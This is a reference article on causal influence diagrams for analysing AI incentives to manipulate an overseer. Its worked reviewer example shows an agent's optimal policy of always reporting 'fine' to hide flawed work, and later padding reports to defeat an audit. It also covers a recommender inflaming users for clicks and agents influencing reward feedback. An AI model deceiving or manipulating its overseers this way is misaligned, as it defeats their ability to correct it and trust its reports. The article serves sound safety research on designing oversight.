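# Causal influence diagram analyses of AI incentives to influence an overseer's decisions

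## Reading a causal influence diagram that contains an overseer

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decision, the things that affect that decision or follow from it, and the quantity the agent tries to maximise. Its arrows run from causes to effects. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what an AI system has a reason to do, given its training objective.

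Many AI systems work under an overseer, a person or another system whose judgement can correct, reward or stop them. If an agent's score depends on that judgement, and the agent's actions affect it, then maximising the score may give the agent a reason to influence the overseer rather than do the task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this worry in 2019 about advanced AI in general. If a causal influence diagram includes the overseer, an analyst can trace its paths to check for this problem and see which design change would remove it.

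Influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s, before their use in analyzing AI incentives. Howard and Matheson (2005) write in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* that a single diagram replaced awkward decision trees and showed both the order of the decisions and the information each was based on. An arrow in such a diagram need not represent a cause. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, first published in 1994, Heckerman (2013) argued that ordinary influence diagrams represent cause inadequately and introduced a special class called causal influence diagrams. Judea Pearl's causal models supplied the theory of interventions and counterfactuals, and in 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid combined these models with influence diagrams in what he called a functional influence diagram.

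Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), whose definitions underlie most of what follows, uses them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if training makes it good at its objective. The predictions therefore assume that training brings the system close to an optimal policy for the objective in the graph.

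### Nodes, arrows and a reviewer

A CID is a directed acyclic graph, which means that one-way arrows connect its nodes and following them never leads back to the starting node. It has three types of node. A decision node (usually drawn as a square) represents a choice the agent makes. A utility node (a diamond) represents a number the agent tries to maximize, and no arrows leave it. Every other variable is a structure node (a circle or oval), which the older literature calls a chance node.

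Arrows into structure and utility nodes are causal. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it chooses. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, an early work on the subject, uses the same convention. If there is no link from a variable to the decision, the agent chooses without knowing its value.

The running example is an invention for this reference, and no study supplied its numbers. An agent has carried out a piece of work, X, which is sound with probability 0.8 and flawed with probability 0.2. The agent sees X and sends a report, D, that reads either "fine" or "problem". A reviewer reads the report and makes a choice, H, to continue the task or stop it. The agent's utility, U, is 1 if the task continues and 0 if it stops. The graph is

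X → D → H → U.

Much of the diagram's meaning is in its missing arrows. There is no arrow from X to H, so the reviewer learns about the work only through the report. There is no arrow from X to U, so the agent gains as much from flawed work as from sound work, provided the work continues. There is no direct arrow from D to U, so the report's wording matters to the agent only through the reviewer's reaction. Each missing arrow is an assumption about the system that a designer could make false. For example, letting the reviewer inspect the work directly would add the arrow X → H.

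### Functions, interventions and counterfactuals

The graph contains no numbers. A structural causal model (SCM), Pearl's form of causal model, adds them. Each variable in an SCM is a function of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and of its own background variable, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. The background variables are independent of one another and are the only source of chance in the model. In the example, the background variable for X is a weighted coin that comes up "sound" 80% of the time. If the reviewer continues on "fine" and stops on "problem", that rule is the function for H. The function for U turns "continue" into 1 and "stop" into 0.

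The decision node has no function until the agent chooses one. Everitt and colleagues define a structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") as a CID together with a probability distribution over the background variables and a function for every node except the decisions. A policy supplies the missing function by mapping the agent's observations, and a private source of randomness if needed, to a decision. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes.

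In the example, let *a* be the probability that the agent reports "fine" when the work is sound, and *b* the probability that it reports "fine" when the work is flawed. The agent's expected utility is 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*. An honest agent has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its expected utility is 0.8. The optimal policy is to always report "fine" (*a* = *b* = 1), which has an expected utility of 1.

In a SCIM, the agent can send "fine" about flawed work, because a policy may pair any observation with any available decision. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the SCIM to models that can limit the agent's available decisions depending on the circumstances. These models can also have inputs with no probability distribution.

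Once a policy is fixed, one can ask what would happen if someone changed a variable. The do-operation, written do(D = problem), replaces the function for D with the constant "problem" and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that D is "problem". If the agent is honest, an outsider who reads "problem" can conclude that the work is flawed. If the outsider instead forges a report of "problem", the probability that the work is flawed is still 0.2, because the forgery removes the arrow from X to D. The reviewer stops the task in either case.

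A variable's value under an intervention is its potential response, written with a subscript. In the example $H_{problem}$ is "stop", and $U_{problem}$ is 0.

A nested counterfactual puts one potential response inside another. $U_{H_d}$ is the value U would take if H behaved as it would under D = *d* while everything else, including D, stayed as it was. In the plain reviewer example this equals $U_d$, since D affects U only through H. The two can differ when D also affects U directly. Suppose a "problem" report requires paperwork that lowers U by 0.1, which adds an arrow D → U, and the agent has in fact sent "fine", so that U = 1. Forcing the report to "problem" gives $U_d$ = −0.1, because the task stops and the agent has to do the paperwork. The nested counterfactual $U_{H_d}$ is 0, because the reviewer stops the task as if they had read "problem", but the agent sent "fine" and has no paperwork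 to do. The drop from 1 to 0 is the part of the effect that runs through the reviewer.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system that recommends posts. The post D affects the user's opinion O, and both affect the number of clicks U. $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks on the default post from a user whose opinion a different post *d* has shifted. They use this kind of quantity to define an instrumental control incentive, which is roughly a reason for the agent to influence a variable for the sake of utility.

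Some counterfactual questions also involve evidence about what really happened. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out Pearl's procedure for answering them: update the background variables on the evidence, apply the intervention, then compute the result in the altered model. For example, suppose a less predictable reviewer follows the report with probability 0.6, lets everything through with probability 0.2 and stops everything with probability 0.2. The agent sent "fine" and the task continued, and we want to know whether the task would have stopped if the report had been "problem". The evidence rules out the case in which the reviewer stops everything. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.8, and the reviewer follows the report in 0.6 of that, so the task would have stopped with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Without the evidence, do(D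 = problem) would stop the task with probability 0.8.

That answer depends on the functions as well as the probabilities. For example, a contrary reviewer follows the report with probability 0.8 and does the opposite with probability 0.2. Like the moody reviewer, they continue 80% of the time after "fine" and 20% of the time after "problem", so nobody could tell the two apart by planting one report per task and watching what happened. But given the evidence, the contrary reviewer must be following the report, so the answer to the same question is yes with certainty.

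Although the SCIM descends from a diagram of Dawid's, he has long objected to relying on deterministic functions of this sort. Dawid (2014) recommends a decision-theoretic approach that uses neither these functions nor potential responses, arguing that it is simpler both philosophically and mathematically. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, suggests that the cleanest causal graph is one with extra nodes to mark interventions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an earlier paper on the same framework, reports his view that a suitable probabilistic model answers counterfactual questions more accurately. His objection has no force against the reviewer with a fixed rule, whose function is clear, but it has some force against a model of a real person, whose function nobody knows.

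Everitt and colleagues still keep the functions so that analysts can ask counterfactual questions that involve intervening upstream of the decision. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether the agent would report differently if the work had been flawed has to intervene on X. Howard's canonical form, an older type of influence diagram, also has the functions but supports counterfactuals only downstream of the decision.

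### Reading independence off the graph: d-separation

Much of the analysis needs no functions. It uses d-separation, a test that finds which variables must be independent because of the shape of the graph alone. To apply it by hand to two nodes, given a set Z of nodes whose values are known, one lists every path between the two. A path may follow arrows in either direction but may not visit a node twice. One then looks at each intermediate node W on each path.

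- If W sits in a chain (A → W → B) or a fork (A ← W → B), it blocks the path when W is in Z.
- If W is a collider (A → W ← B), it blocks the path unless W, or some descendant of W, is in Z.

One blocking node is enough to close a path. Z d-separates the two nodes if it closes every path between them.

In the reviewer example, the only path between X and U is a chain. When nothing is known, the path is open, and an honest agent's flawed work makes a stop more likely. Once D is known, the path is closed, so the state of the work tells someone who has read the report nothing more about whether the task will be stopped. A test of this form determines whether an observation can be useful to the agent.

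Colliders are counterintuitive, and adding another variable makes them easier to understand. Suppose the reviewer's workload, W, also affects the decision, so that D → H ← W. The report and the workload are independent. But once someone learns that the reviewer stopped the task, a "fine" report makes a heavy workload a more likely explanation, so the two variables become dependent. Learning U has the same effect, because U is a descendant of H.

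Hammond and colleagues work through a graph with the arrows R → S, R → A, S → A and S → B (variables relabelled here to avoid a clash). Two paths connect A and B. Conditioning on R closes the path A ← R → S → B, because R is the middle of a fork, but A ← S → B stays open, so A and B are not independent given R. They are independent given S, which closes both paths.

If Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z in every model with that graph. If it does not, they are dependent given Z in at least one such model, though perhaps not in the one that interests the analyst. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues say that a graph "admits" an incentive when some SCIM with that graph has it. The graph can rule out an incentive, but confirming one also requires the model's functions and probabilities. They also point out that an observation may be statistically related to utility without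 benefiting an agent that uses it. They therefore proved separately that, for every graph with an open path, some model exists in which the observation raises the best attainable utility.

### The overseer as structure node or decision node

The reviewer's choice H has so far been a structure node with a fixed function. But the reviewer is also a decision-maker, so one can draw H as a decision node instead.

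Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, model one situation as both an influence diagram and a multi-agent influence diagram. A state sends an explicit or vague deterrent message, and an adversary then attacks or holds back. In the influence diagram, the attack is a chance node, and only the deterring state makes a decision. In the multi-agent version, the adversary has its own decision node and utility, and each side chooses based on what the other is likely to do.

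Treating the reviewer as a decision-maker requires giving them a utility, V, which is 1 when they continue sound work or stop flawed work and 0 otherwise. This adds the arrows X → V and H → V, and turns the arrow D → H into an information link. The result is what Hammond and colleagues call a structural causal game. Each decision-maker has its own decision and utility nodes, and every other variable has a function. The model becomes an SCM once all the decision-makers have deterministic policies.

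Fixing the reviewer's policy turns the game into a single-agent model. H has a function again and becomes a structure node, V no longer matters to the agent's problem, and the result is a SCIM with one decision. This matters because Everitt and colleagues prove their graphical theorems for a single decision. They say this setting includes supervised learning, contextual bandits (one-off choices with feedback) and the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step control. They also note that earlier work reduces several decisions to one by assigning policies to the later ones, which is what happens to the reviewer here.

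The simplification removes the reviewer's ability to adapt. Under the fixed rule, an agent that always reports "fine" earns 1 however often the work is flawed. If the reviewer instead knows the agent's policy and pursues V, they ignore the report, since it carries no information, and decide based on how often the work is sound. When 80% of the work is sound, they continue, and the agent still earns 1. If 60% of the work were flawed, they would stop everything, and the agent would earn 0. A structure node therefore suits an overseer who follows a written protocol or settled habits, or who does not know how the agent behaves. A decision node suits an overseer who learns and adjusts.

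Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference numerically with a job market in which, as in the reviewer example, one side knows something that the other can judge only by a signal. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The worker's utility, unlike the reporting agent's, therefore also has direct arrows from the temperament and the signal. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

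If someone forces the worker to attend university without the firm's knowledge, the firm keeps its existing hiring rule. In one of the game's equilibria (pairs of policies in which each is a best reply to the other), that rule rejects graduates, and the worker's expected utility is −1.5. If instead a lottery with even odds decides who attends, and the firm learns of it before settling its rule, a degree no longer indicates temperament. The firm's best policy is then to hire everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25. Hammond and colleagues call the secret change a post-policy intervention and the announced one a pre-policy intervention. When the reviewer is a structure node, every change to the agent's reports is post-policy, and the reviewer keeps reading them by the old rule.

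## A reviewer who reads the agent's report and may stop the task

A reviewer who follows a fixed rule is a structure node, so the agent's report is the only decision in the reviewer example. Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for graphs with one decision. *Value of information* is what the agent would gain from knowing a variable. A *response incentive* exists when the agent's decision must depend on a variable. *Value of control* is what the agent would gain from setting a variable, and an *instrumental control incentive* exists when the agent's decision can change its utility through a variable. Each concept has a formula that requires the functions and probabilities of a particular model, and a graphical criterion that requires only the arrows.

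In the plain example, X → D → H → U, the work is sound with probability 0.8, the reviewer lets the task continue only if the agent reports "fine", and the agent earns 1 if the task continues.

### What the agent would gain from knowing

Let $\mathcal{V}^*$ be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a model. A variable X has value of information if $\mathcal{V}^*$ is higher when the agent sees X before deciding than when it does not:

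$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D})$$

The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect, because a link from a consequence of the decision back to the decision would create a cycle.

In the example, the agent can earn 1 by always reporting "fine", whether or not it sees the work, so the work has no value of information. The reviewer's mood can have some, as with the contrary reviewer, who does the opposite of what the report suggests on 20% of tasks. A mood node M with an arrow M → H represents this. An agent that cannot see the mood does best by always reporting "fine", which earns 0.8 on average. An agent that can see it earns 1 by reporting "problem" when the mood is contrary and "fine" otherwise. The mood therefore has a value of information of 0.2, and the work still has none.

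The graphical criterion (Theorem 9 in the 2021 paper) starts by adding the link X → D if it is missing. It then asks whether X is a requisite observation. X is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the agent's other observations together d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision:

$$X \perp U^D \mid (Pa^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

Here $Pa^D$ is the set of nodes with links into the decision, and $U^D$ is the set of downstream utility nodes. The graph admits value of information for X, meaning that X has value of information in some model with the graph, if and only if X is requisite once the link from X to D is in place. In the example, D blocks the only path from X to U, so the work has no value of information in any model with this graph, however often the work is flawed and whatever rule the reviewer follows. The mood affects U through H, which the agent has not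 observed when it reports, so the mood is requisite.

### What the report has to depend on

A policy *responds* to X if some intervention on X would change the decision. Formally, $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some value *x* and some setting ε of the background variables. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. If the agent received the same reward whatever it reported, the work would have no response incentive, because always reporting "fine", which ignores the work, would be as good as reporting honestly.

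To apply the criterion (Theorem 12), one deletes every information link from a nonrequisite observation, which gives the *minimal reduction* of the graph. The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. In the example, this removes X → D, the only arrow out of X, so the graph admits no response incentive on the work.

The proof uses the fact that some optimal policy always ignores the nonrequisite observations. Such a policy can be made from any optimal policy by choosing one possible value of the nonrequisite observation and acting as if that value were always observed. Given the decision and the other observations, utility does not depend on the ignored one, so the new policy earns as much as the old. In the example, the new policy treats all work as it would treat sound work, and reports "fine". *Incentive-Responsive Agents*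 (Su, 2026) reaches the same result in a model of contracts for AI assistants, where the best report is always "success" if nobody verifies the outcome and a claim of success earns any bonus.

A response incentive can also apply to a variable the agent never sees. Suppose the agent's reward does depend on the work, which gives it a reason to report truthfully, and a faulty instrument sometimes spoils the work. A fault changes the work, which changes the report, so the report responds to the instrument. Yet the instrument has no value of information, because an agent that has seen the work gains nothing by also inspecting the instrument. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts applicants' university grades from their gender and high school. In their graph, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade, so the graph admits a response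 incentive on race even though the model never observes race. It admits none on gender, which does not affect grades in the graph.

A response incentive is often a warning sign in fairness analyses, but designers usually want one in oversight, because a reviewer needs reports that change when the work is flawed.

### What the agent would control, and what it can

A variable has value of control if the agent could earn more by choosing that variable's function. The new function, written $g^X$, must take the same inputs as the old one:

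$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}]$$

A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node (Theorem 16). The reviewer's mood has such a path. If the agent could set the mood so that every reviewer followed the report, it would earn 1 rather than 0.8. But the agent's report does not affect the mood, so the agent cannot use it to get this gain.

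The first version of the theory did not separate what an agent would like to control from what it can control. In 2019, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* used the term "intervention incentive" for what the 2021 paper calls value of control. It added that, on a literal reading of the model, an agent can do nothing about a node its decisions do not affect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objected that such definitions overstate the incentives that shape a policy. Under these definitions, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about, and a pilot whose altitude sensors were broken beyond repair would still have an "observation incentive", the 2019 term for value of information, on altitude. The 2020 paper proposed control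 incentives and response incentives, which take into account what the agent can affect and what can affect it. The 2021 paper kept all four concepts, gave the two older ones their names from decision analysis, and renamed control incentives "instrumental control incentives".

An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy π*, replacing X with the value it would take under some other decision *d* changes expected utility:

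$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D]$$

Here $pa^D$ is what the agent has observed. The left side is a nested counterfactual.

In the example, the only optimal policy is "always fine", so the agent expects to get 1 whatever it sees. If the reviewer behaved as they would after reading "problem", the task would stop and the agent would get 0. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on H, whether the work is sound or flawed. Everitt and colleagues likewise interpret Russell's worry about AI systems manipulating their overseers as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

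Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post from their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, explain the definition using two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other has all the remaining effects. For example, if the report goes to the reviewer and also to an office that charges the agent for paperwork, the reviewer gets one copy and the office gets the other. There is a control incentive on H if changing only the reviewer's copy changes the agent's utility.

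A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node (Theorem 18). The "only if" direction has a short proof. If there is no such path, then either D does not reach X or X does not reach any utility node. In the first case, changing the decision does not change X, so $X_d = X$ and therefore $U_{X_d} = U$. In the second, changing X does not change utility, so again $U_{X_d} = U$. The two expectations are therefore equal under every policy, and there is no incentive.

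Proving the other half requires building a model that has the incentive whenever the path exists. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, does this by copying a value along the path. The decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and all other variables are fixed at 0. The agent chooses 1 and earns 1. Forcing X to the value it would have if the decision were 0 makes every later node on the path 0, so the agent earns 0. The reviewer who continues only on "fine" is an example, with H copying the report and U copying H.

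In a particular model, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive without having value of control. Under the plain rule, the agent already earns 1, the most it can, so it would gain nothing from choosing the reviewer's function, and H has no value of control. H still has an instrumental control incentive because the agent's utility depends on its existing influence over H.

### Paying for sound work, and auditing the report

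A designer who wants honest reports can start by making the agent's utility depend on the work, which adds the arrow X → U. Suppose the agent gets 1 if sound work continues, −1 if flawed work continues and 0 if the task stops. An honest agent then has an expected utility of 0.8, while one that always reports "fine" has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The work is now a requisite observation, because the report does not block the path X → U. Every optimal policy reports flaws, so there is now a response incentive on X. The instrumental control incentive on H remains, because the report still affects utility through the reviewer.

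The arrow alone does not guarantee honesty. If continuing flawed work earned 0.1 instead of −1, "always fine" would earn 0.82, more than honesty would. The graph would be the same, but the work would have no response incentive.

The arrow X → U is also justified only if somebody can judge the work independently of the report. The designer may have appointed a reviewer because nobody could do this easily. If the reviewer's opinion after reading the report is the only measure of quality, the model has no direct arrow X → U, and the agent is again rewarded for whatever opinion its report can produce.

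An audit asks for less, since an auditor can check a sample. Go back to paying the agent 1 whenever the task continues, and let an auditor inspect the work and find a flaw, if there is one, with probability *q*. An agent caught reporting "fine" about flawed work gets −3 in place of its 1. If A is the auditor's finding, this adds the arrows X → A, A → U and D → U. A lie about flawed work now earns

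$$(1-q) - 3q = 1 - 4q,$$

while admitting the flaw earns 0. Lying therefore pays only if *q* is below 0.25. With *q* = 0.1, "always fine" earns 0.92 against 0.8 for honesty. With *q* = 0.5 it earns 0.6. At exactly 0.25 the two policies tie, and there is no response incentive because one of the optimal policies ignores the work. The graph is the same at every value of *q* between 0 and 1. It permits a response incentive on the work, and the numbers decide whether there is one.

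An agent would also value knowing in advance what the auditor will find. With *q* = 0.5, an honest agent earns 0.8. One that could foresee the finding would lie only about the flaws the auditor will miss, which occur in a tenth of all tasks, and earn 0.9. It would then have no use for its own view of the work, because the auditor's finding and the report together block every path from X to U. The agent would report whatever the auditor was going to find, so the reviewer would learn nothing from the report that the auditor could not have told them.

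The audit works only if the agent cannot affect it. Suppose the agent can pad a "fine" report with reassuring detail that lowers the auditor's chance of finding a flaw from 0.5 to 0.1. This adds an arrow D → A. A padded lie earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so lying is again the better choice, and A now has an instrumental control incentive. The same arrow appears if the auditor saves effort by checking only tasks with "fine" reports, which is sensible. A then meets the criterion too, even though the agent can influence the audit only by admitting a flaw to avoid it.

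The table shows how each change affects the two incentives that matter most to the reviewer. It also includes a design in which the agent's reward depends on whether its report is accurate rather than on whether the task continues.

| Change to X → D → H → U | Graph admits control incentive on H | Graph admits response incentive on X | Optimal report in the example | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
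| None | Yes | No | Always "fine" | The report carries no information |
| Cut D → H: reviewer does not read the report | No | No | Any | The reviewer loses what the agent knows |
| Cut H → U: pay ignores the reviewer's choice | No | No | Any | Nothing rewards honesty |
| Add X → U: pay depends on the work | Yes | Yes | Honest | Somebody must judge the work itself |
| Add an audit the agent cannot affect | Yes | Yes | Honest if *q* > 0.25 | Auditor must find enough flaws |
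| Add an audit the agent can affect | Yes, and on A | Yes | "Fine", padded if the work is flawed | The audit needs its own protection |
| Replace H → U with X → U and D → U: pay for accuracy | No | Yes | Honest | Somebody must know the truth about the work |

Cutting D → H or H → U removes the control incentive by making the report pointless, for the reviewer in the first case and for the agent in the second. Rewarding accuracy is the only change in the table that removes the control incentive on the reviewer and still gives the agent a reason to be honest, but it requires the most information about the work. Path-specific objectives are a more general way to remove the path through the overseer from the agent's objective.

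### The criterion does not separate informing from manipulating

The criterion marks H whether the agent lies about every flaw or reports every flaw. In the version with X → U, the honest agent has an instrumental control incentive on the reviewer because its reports lead the reviewer to stop flawed work, as good reports should. This is the most serious objection to using the criterion as a test for manipulation.

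Clark's single-author preprint *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the point with a five-node diagram. Arrows run from the agent's policy to its conduct, then to the overseer's observation of that conduct, the overseer's decision whether to veto, and the outcome. Another arrow runs directly from the policy to the outcome, and there may be one directly from the policy to the observation. An honest agent changes what the overseer observes by behaving differently, while a manipulative one uses the direct arrow to the observation to change it without changing its behaviour. In both cases a directed path runs from the policy through the observation to the outcome, so the criterion marks the observation.

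Clark proposes to separate the two cases by holding the observation truthful. If the best policy then achieves as much reward as before, the agent was influencing the overseer only through its actual conduct. In the reviewer example, this means forcing the report to be truthful. If the agent is rewarded only for continuation, its best result falls from 1 to 0.8. With X → U and the penalty for flawed work, it stays at 0.8. With an audit, it falls by 0.2 − 0.8*q* when *q* is below 0.25 and does not fall when *q* is higher. The test gives the right answers here, but applying it requires the numbers as well as the graph. Clark also notes that the diagram assumes the direct arrow exists, and that the criterion does not determine whether a given policy exploits the incentive.

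The objection does not affect the criterion's negative verdicts. If no path runs from the decision through the reviewer to utility, the soundness proof shows that the agent gains nothing by influencing the reviewer, honestly or otherwise. A positive verdict shows where to look more closely. Everitt and colleagues do not treat every control incentive as a fault. In their redesigned content recommender, the agent still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, which leads it to offer posts the user wants.

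### Effects on the reviewer that earn the agent nothing

An agent can change a reviewer's behaviour without gaining anything from the change. When the agent earns 1 for an accurate report, it has no control incentive on H, but its reports still cause the reviewer to stop a fifth of the tasks. Carey introduces *impact incentives* to cover such side effects. There is an impact incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its expected distance from the value it would have under a baseline policy chosen by the analyst exceeds some threshold.

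Let the distance be 1 when the reviewer's choice on a task differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is "always fine", the agent rewarded for accuracy has an expected distance of 0.2, so there is an impact incentive at any threshold below 0.2. A graph admits an impact incentive on H if and only if H and some utility node are both descendants of D (Carey's Theorem 7). The impact criterion therefore covers every variable that the control criterion marks, as well as descendants of D that do not lie on a directed path from D to a utility node.

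With a truthful baseline, the concept helps distinguish informing from manipulating. When the agent earns 1 for continuation, the optimal policy makes the reviewer continue the 20% of tasks they would have stopped after a truthful report, so the distance from the baseline is 0.2. In the version with X → U, the distance is 0. But the analyst has to supply the baseline, and in many real tasks it is hard to say what a truthful report would have contained.

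Impact *measures*, which earlier researchers proposed as a safety method, add a penalty on such distances to the agent's objective. Carey points out that this penalty makes utility depend on the variable it protects, so the agent gains an instrumental control incentive on that variable and will try to keep it near the baseline.

Penalizing the agent for changing the reviewer's choice can backfire. Suppose the agent is rewarded for accuracy, the baseline is to always report "fine", and the agent loses λ whenever the reviewer's choice differs from what it would have been under the baseline. When the work is flawed, an honest report gets a reward of 1 − λ and a false "fine" gets 0. If λ is greater than 1, the agent hides flaws to keep the reviewer from stopping the task. A truthful baseline would avoid this.

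Carey recommends an impact measure when the designer has a clear idea of how the variable should behave and wants to prevent drift from any source. If the designer is worried only about deliberate manipulation, Carey prefers a path-specific objective, which allows the variable to change for other reasons.

The distance is also hard to measure, because on any one task nobody can see both what the reviewer did and what they would have done under the baseline. Carey suggests comparing the two overall distributions, which experiments can estimate. For the reviewer, that means comparing how often they stop tasks under each policy. This comparison is easier but cruder, since an agent could get the wrong tasks stopped without changing the stopping rate.

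### Limits of a graphical answer

Everitt and colleagues name three limits of their results. The first is that the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In their post on causal foundations, they call the distinction binary and hope for a finer analysis. The graph shows the same control incentive on the reviewer whether continuing the task is worth 1 or 0.001 to the agent. A designer choosing between an audit with *q* = 0.2 and one with *q* = 0.3 gets the same graph for both, although only one of them makes lying profitable.

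The analyst also has to know the causal relations, which data from ordinary operation may not reveal. Under the plain rule, the reviewer continues exactly when the report is "fine". A diagram with arrows D → H and D → U, but no arrow H → U, would therefore predict the same results under every policy the agent could follow. In that diagram the reviewer's choice does not affect the agent's reward, so there is no control incentive on it. Finding out which diagram is right requires overriding the reviewer and checking whether the agent's reward changes. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show that all of a CID's arrows must be causal, a stronger requirement than in earlier definitions. They add that designers often know the relevant arrows because they chose the agent's objective. This is more plausible for the arrow H → U, which the designer sets up, than for how a particular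 human reacts to a report.

Finally, causal diagrams do not easily represent relations that change. A reviewer who has caught one false report may start inspecting the work directly, which adds an arrow X → H partway through the task. The analyst can draw the arrow from the start, but the graph will then admit a response incentive on the work even if the reviewer rarely inspects it.

Carey also points out that two reasonable diagrams of the same system can imply different incentives. His example is Q-learning, in which a system learns a score for each action in each state and then picks the action with the highest score. If the whole system is the agent and reward is its utility, the next state of the world lies on a path from action to reward, and the graph admits a control incentive on it. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest score, the next state is a side effect and has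 no control incentive. The physical system and any harm it does are the same in both cases. The equivalent for the reviewer would be an agent that picks the report with the highest learned score. That score may come entirely from how the reviewer responded in the past, yet a diagram that stops at the score would not show a control incentive on the reviewer.

### More than one decision

An agent may file many reports, and the reviewer may change in response. An analyst can still apply the single-decision theory by holding every policy but one fixed, as in the reviewer example, or by treating the agent's whole policy as one decision.

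The post on causal foundations finds drawbacks in both approaches. Treating the policy as one decision works only with a single agent and doesn't show which step an incentive belongs to. Holding the other policies fixed is awkward because most of the definitions involve changing the model, for example by giving the agent a new observation, and the other parties might adapt to the change. A cautious adversary who learns that an agent has more information may act differently, which can leave the agent worse off. The single-decision criterion is still appropriate if nothing else in the system adapts to the change.

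Adaptation can also produce behaviour that the single-decision criterion misses. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the critic's utility is how accurately it predicts the actual reward. No path from the actor's choice to its utility passes through the state of the world, so the criterion identifies no control incentive on the state. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward.

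Carey reports that in 2022 van Merwijk and colleagues found a complete criterion for which observations can be useful to a single agent that makes several decisions. It applies to graphs in which, at each later decision, the agent either has access to what it knew earlier or can do without it. No complete criterion exists yet for graphs where the agent forgets something that still matters, although Carey proves that in many of them the observations in question can be useful. The 2022 result covers only a single agent, so it does not apply to an agent and a reviewer with different goals.

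## A human whose feedback is the agent's reward

The reviewer in the last section affected the agent's reward only by choosing whether to continue or stop the task. For many AI systems, people's reactions supply the reward itself. In a simple example from Everitt and colleagues, a content recommender's posts shift the user's opinions, and its utility is the number of clicks.

### Clicks as the reward

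The full diagram separates the user's original opinions from the influenced opinions that follow the posts. It also has a node for a model of the original opinions, which the system sees when it chooses the posts. The diagram contains the directed path

posts → influenced opinions → clicks,

so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. It admits none on the original opinions or on the model, because the posts affect neither. Everitt and colleagues give a reason the incentive could matter: a more emotional user may click more predictably, so posts that provoke strong emotions could raise the click rate.

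Suppose a user would click 5 of 10 calm posts. The same user would click 4 of 10 inflammatory posts if each arrived on its own, but seeing ten in a row makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks 7. A system that receives a reward of 1 per click picks the inflammatory series. If the user's opinions had stayed as they would have been after calm posts, that series would have produced a reward of 4, so the system gains 3 by changing the user.

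Everitt and colleagues' redesign rewards the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Because the predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences, there is no longer an arrow from influenced opinions to utility. The system's expected utility is now 5 for the calm series and 4 for the inflammatory one, so it picks the calm series.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. Suppose the designers train it on logs from users who had already read the earlier posts in a series. The model learns that ten inflammatory posts get 7 clicks, and the system picks them again. The diagram still has no path through this user's opinions, because the model's predictions now reflect the anger of past users. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it individually.

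Even with a good model, the posts change the user's opinions as a side effect. A frozen model also goes out of date when users change their minds for good reasons, so designers often want people to keep correcting the reward while the system runs.

### Feedback that trains the reward function

One way to train an agent on human feedback is reward modelling, in which the agent learns a model of the reward from the feedback while it acts. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw this with a feedback node at each step. The feedback depends on what the agent has done so far and on the human's preferences, which the agent cannot observe. The reward at each step depends on the current state and all the earlier feedback. The human has no separate node because their judgement is the function that turns the agent's behaviour into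 feedback. A directed path runs from an action through the feedback to later rewards, so by the path criterion the agent may have an incentive to influence the feedback.

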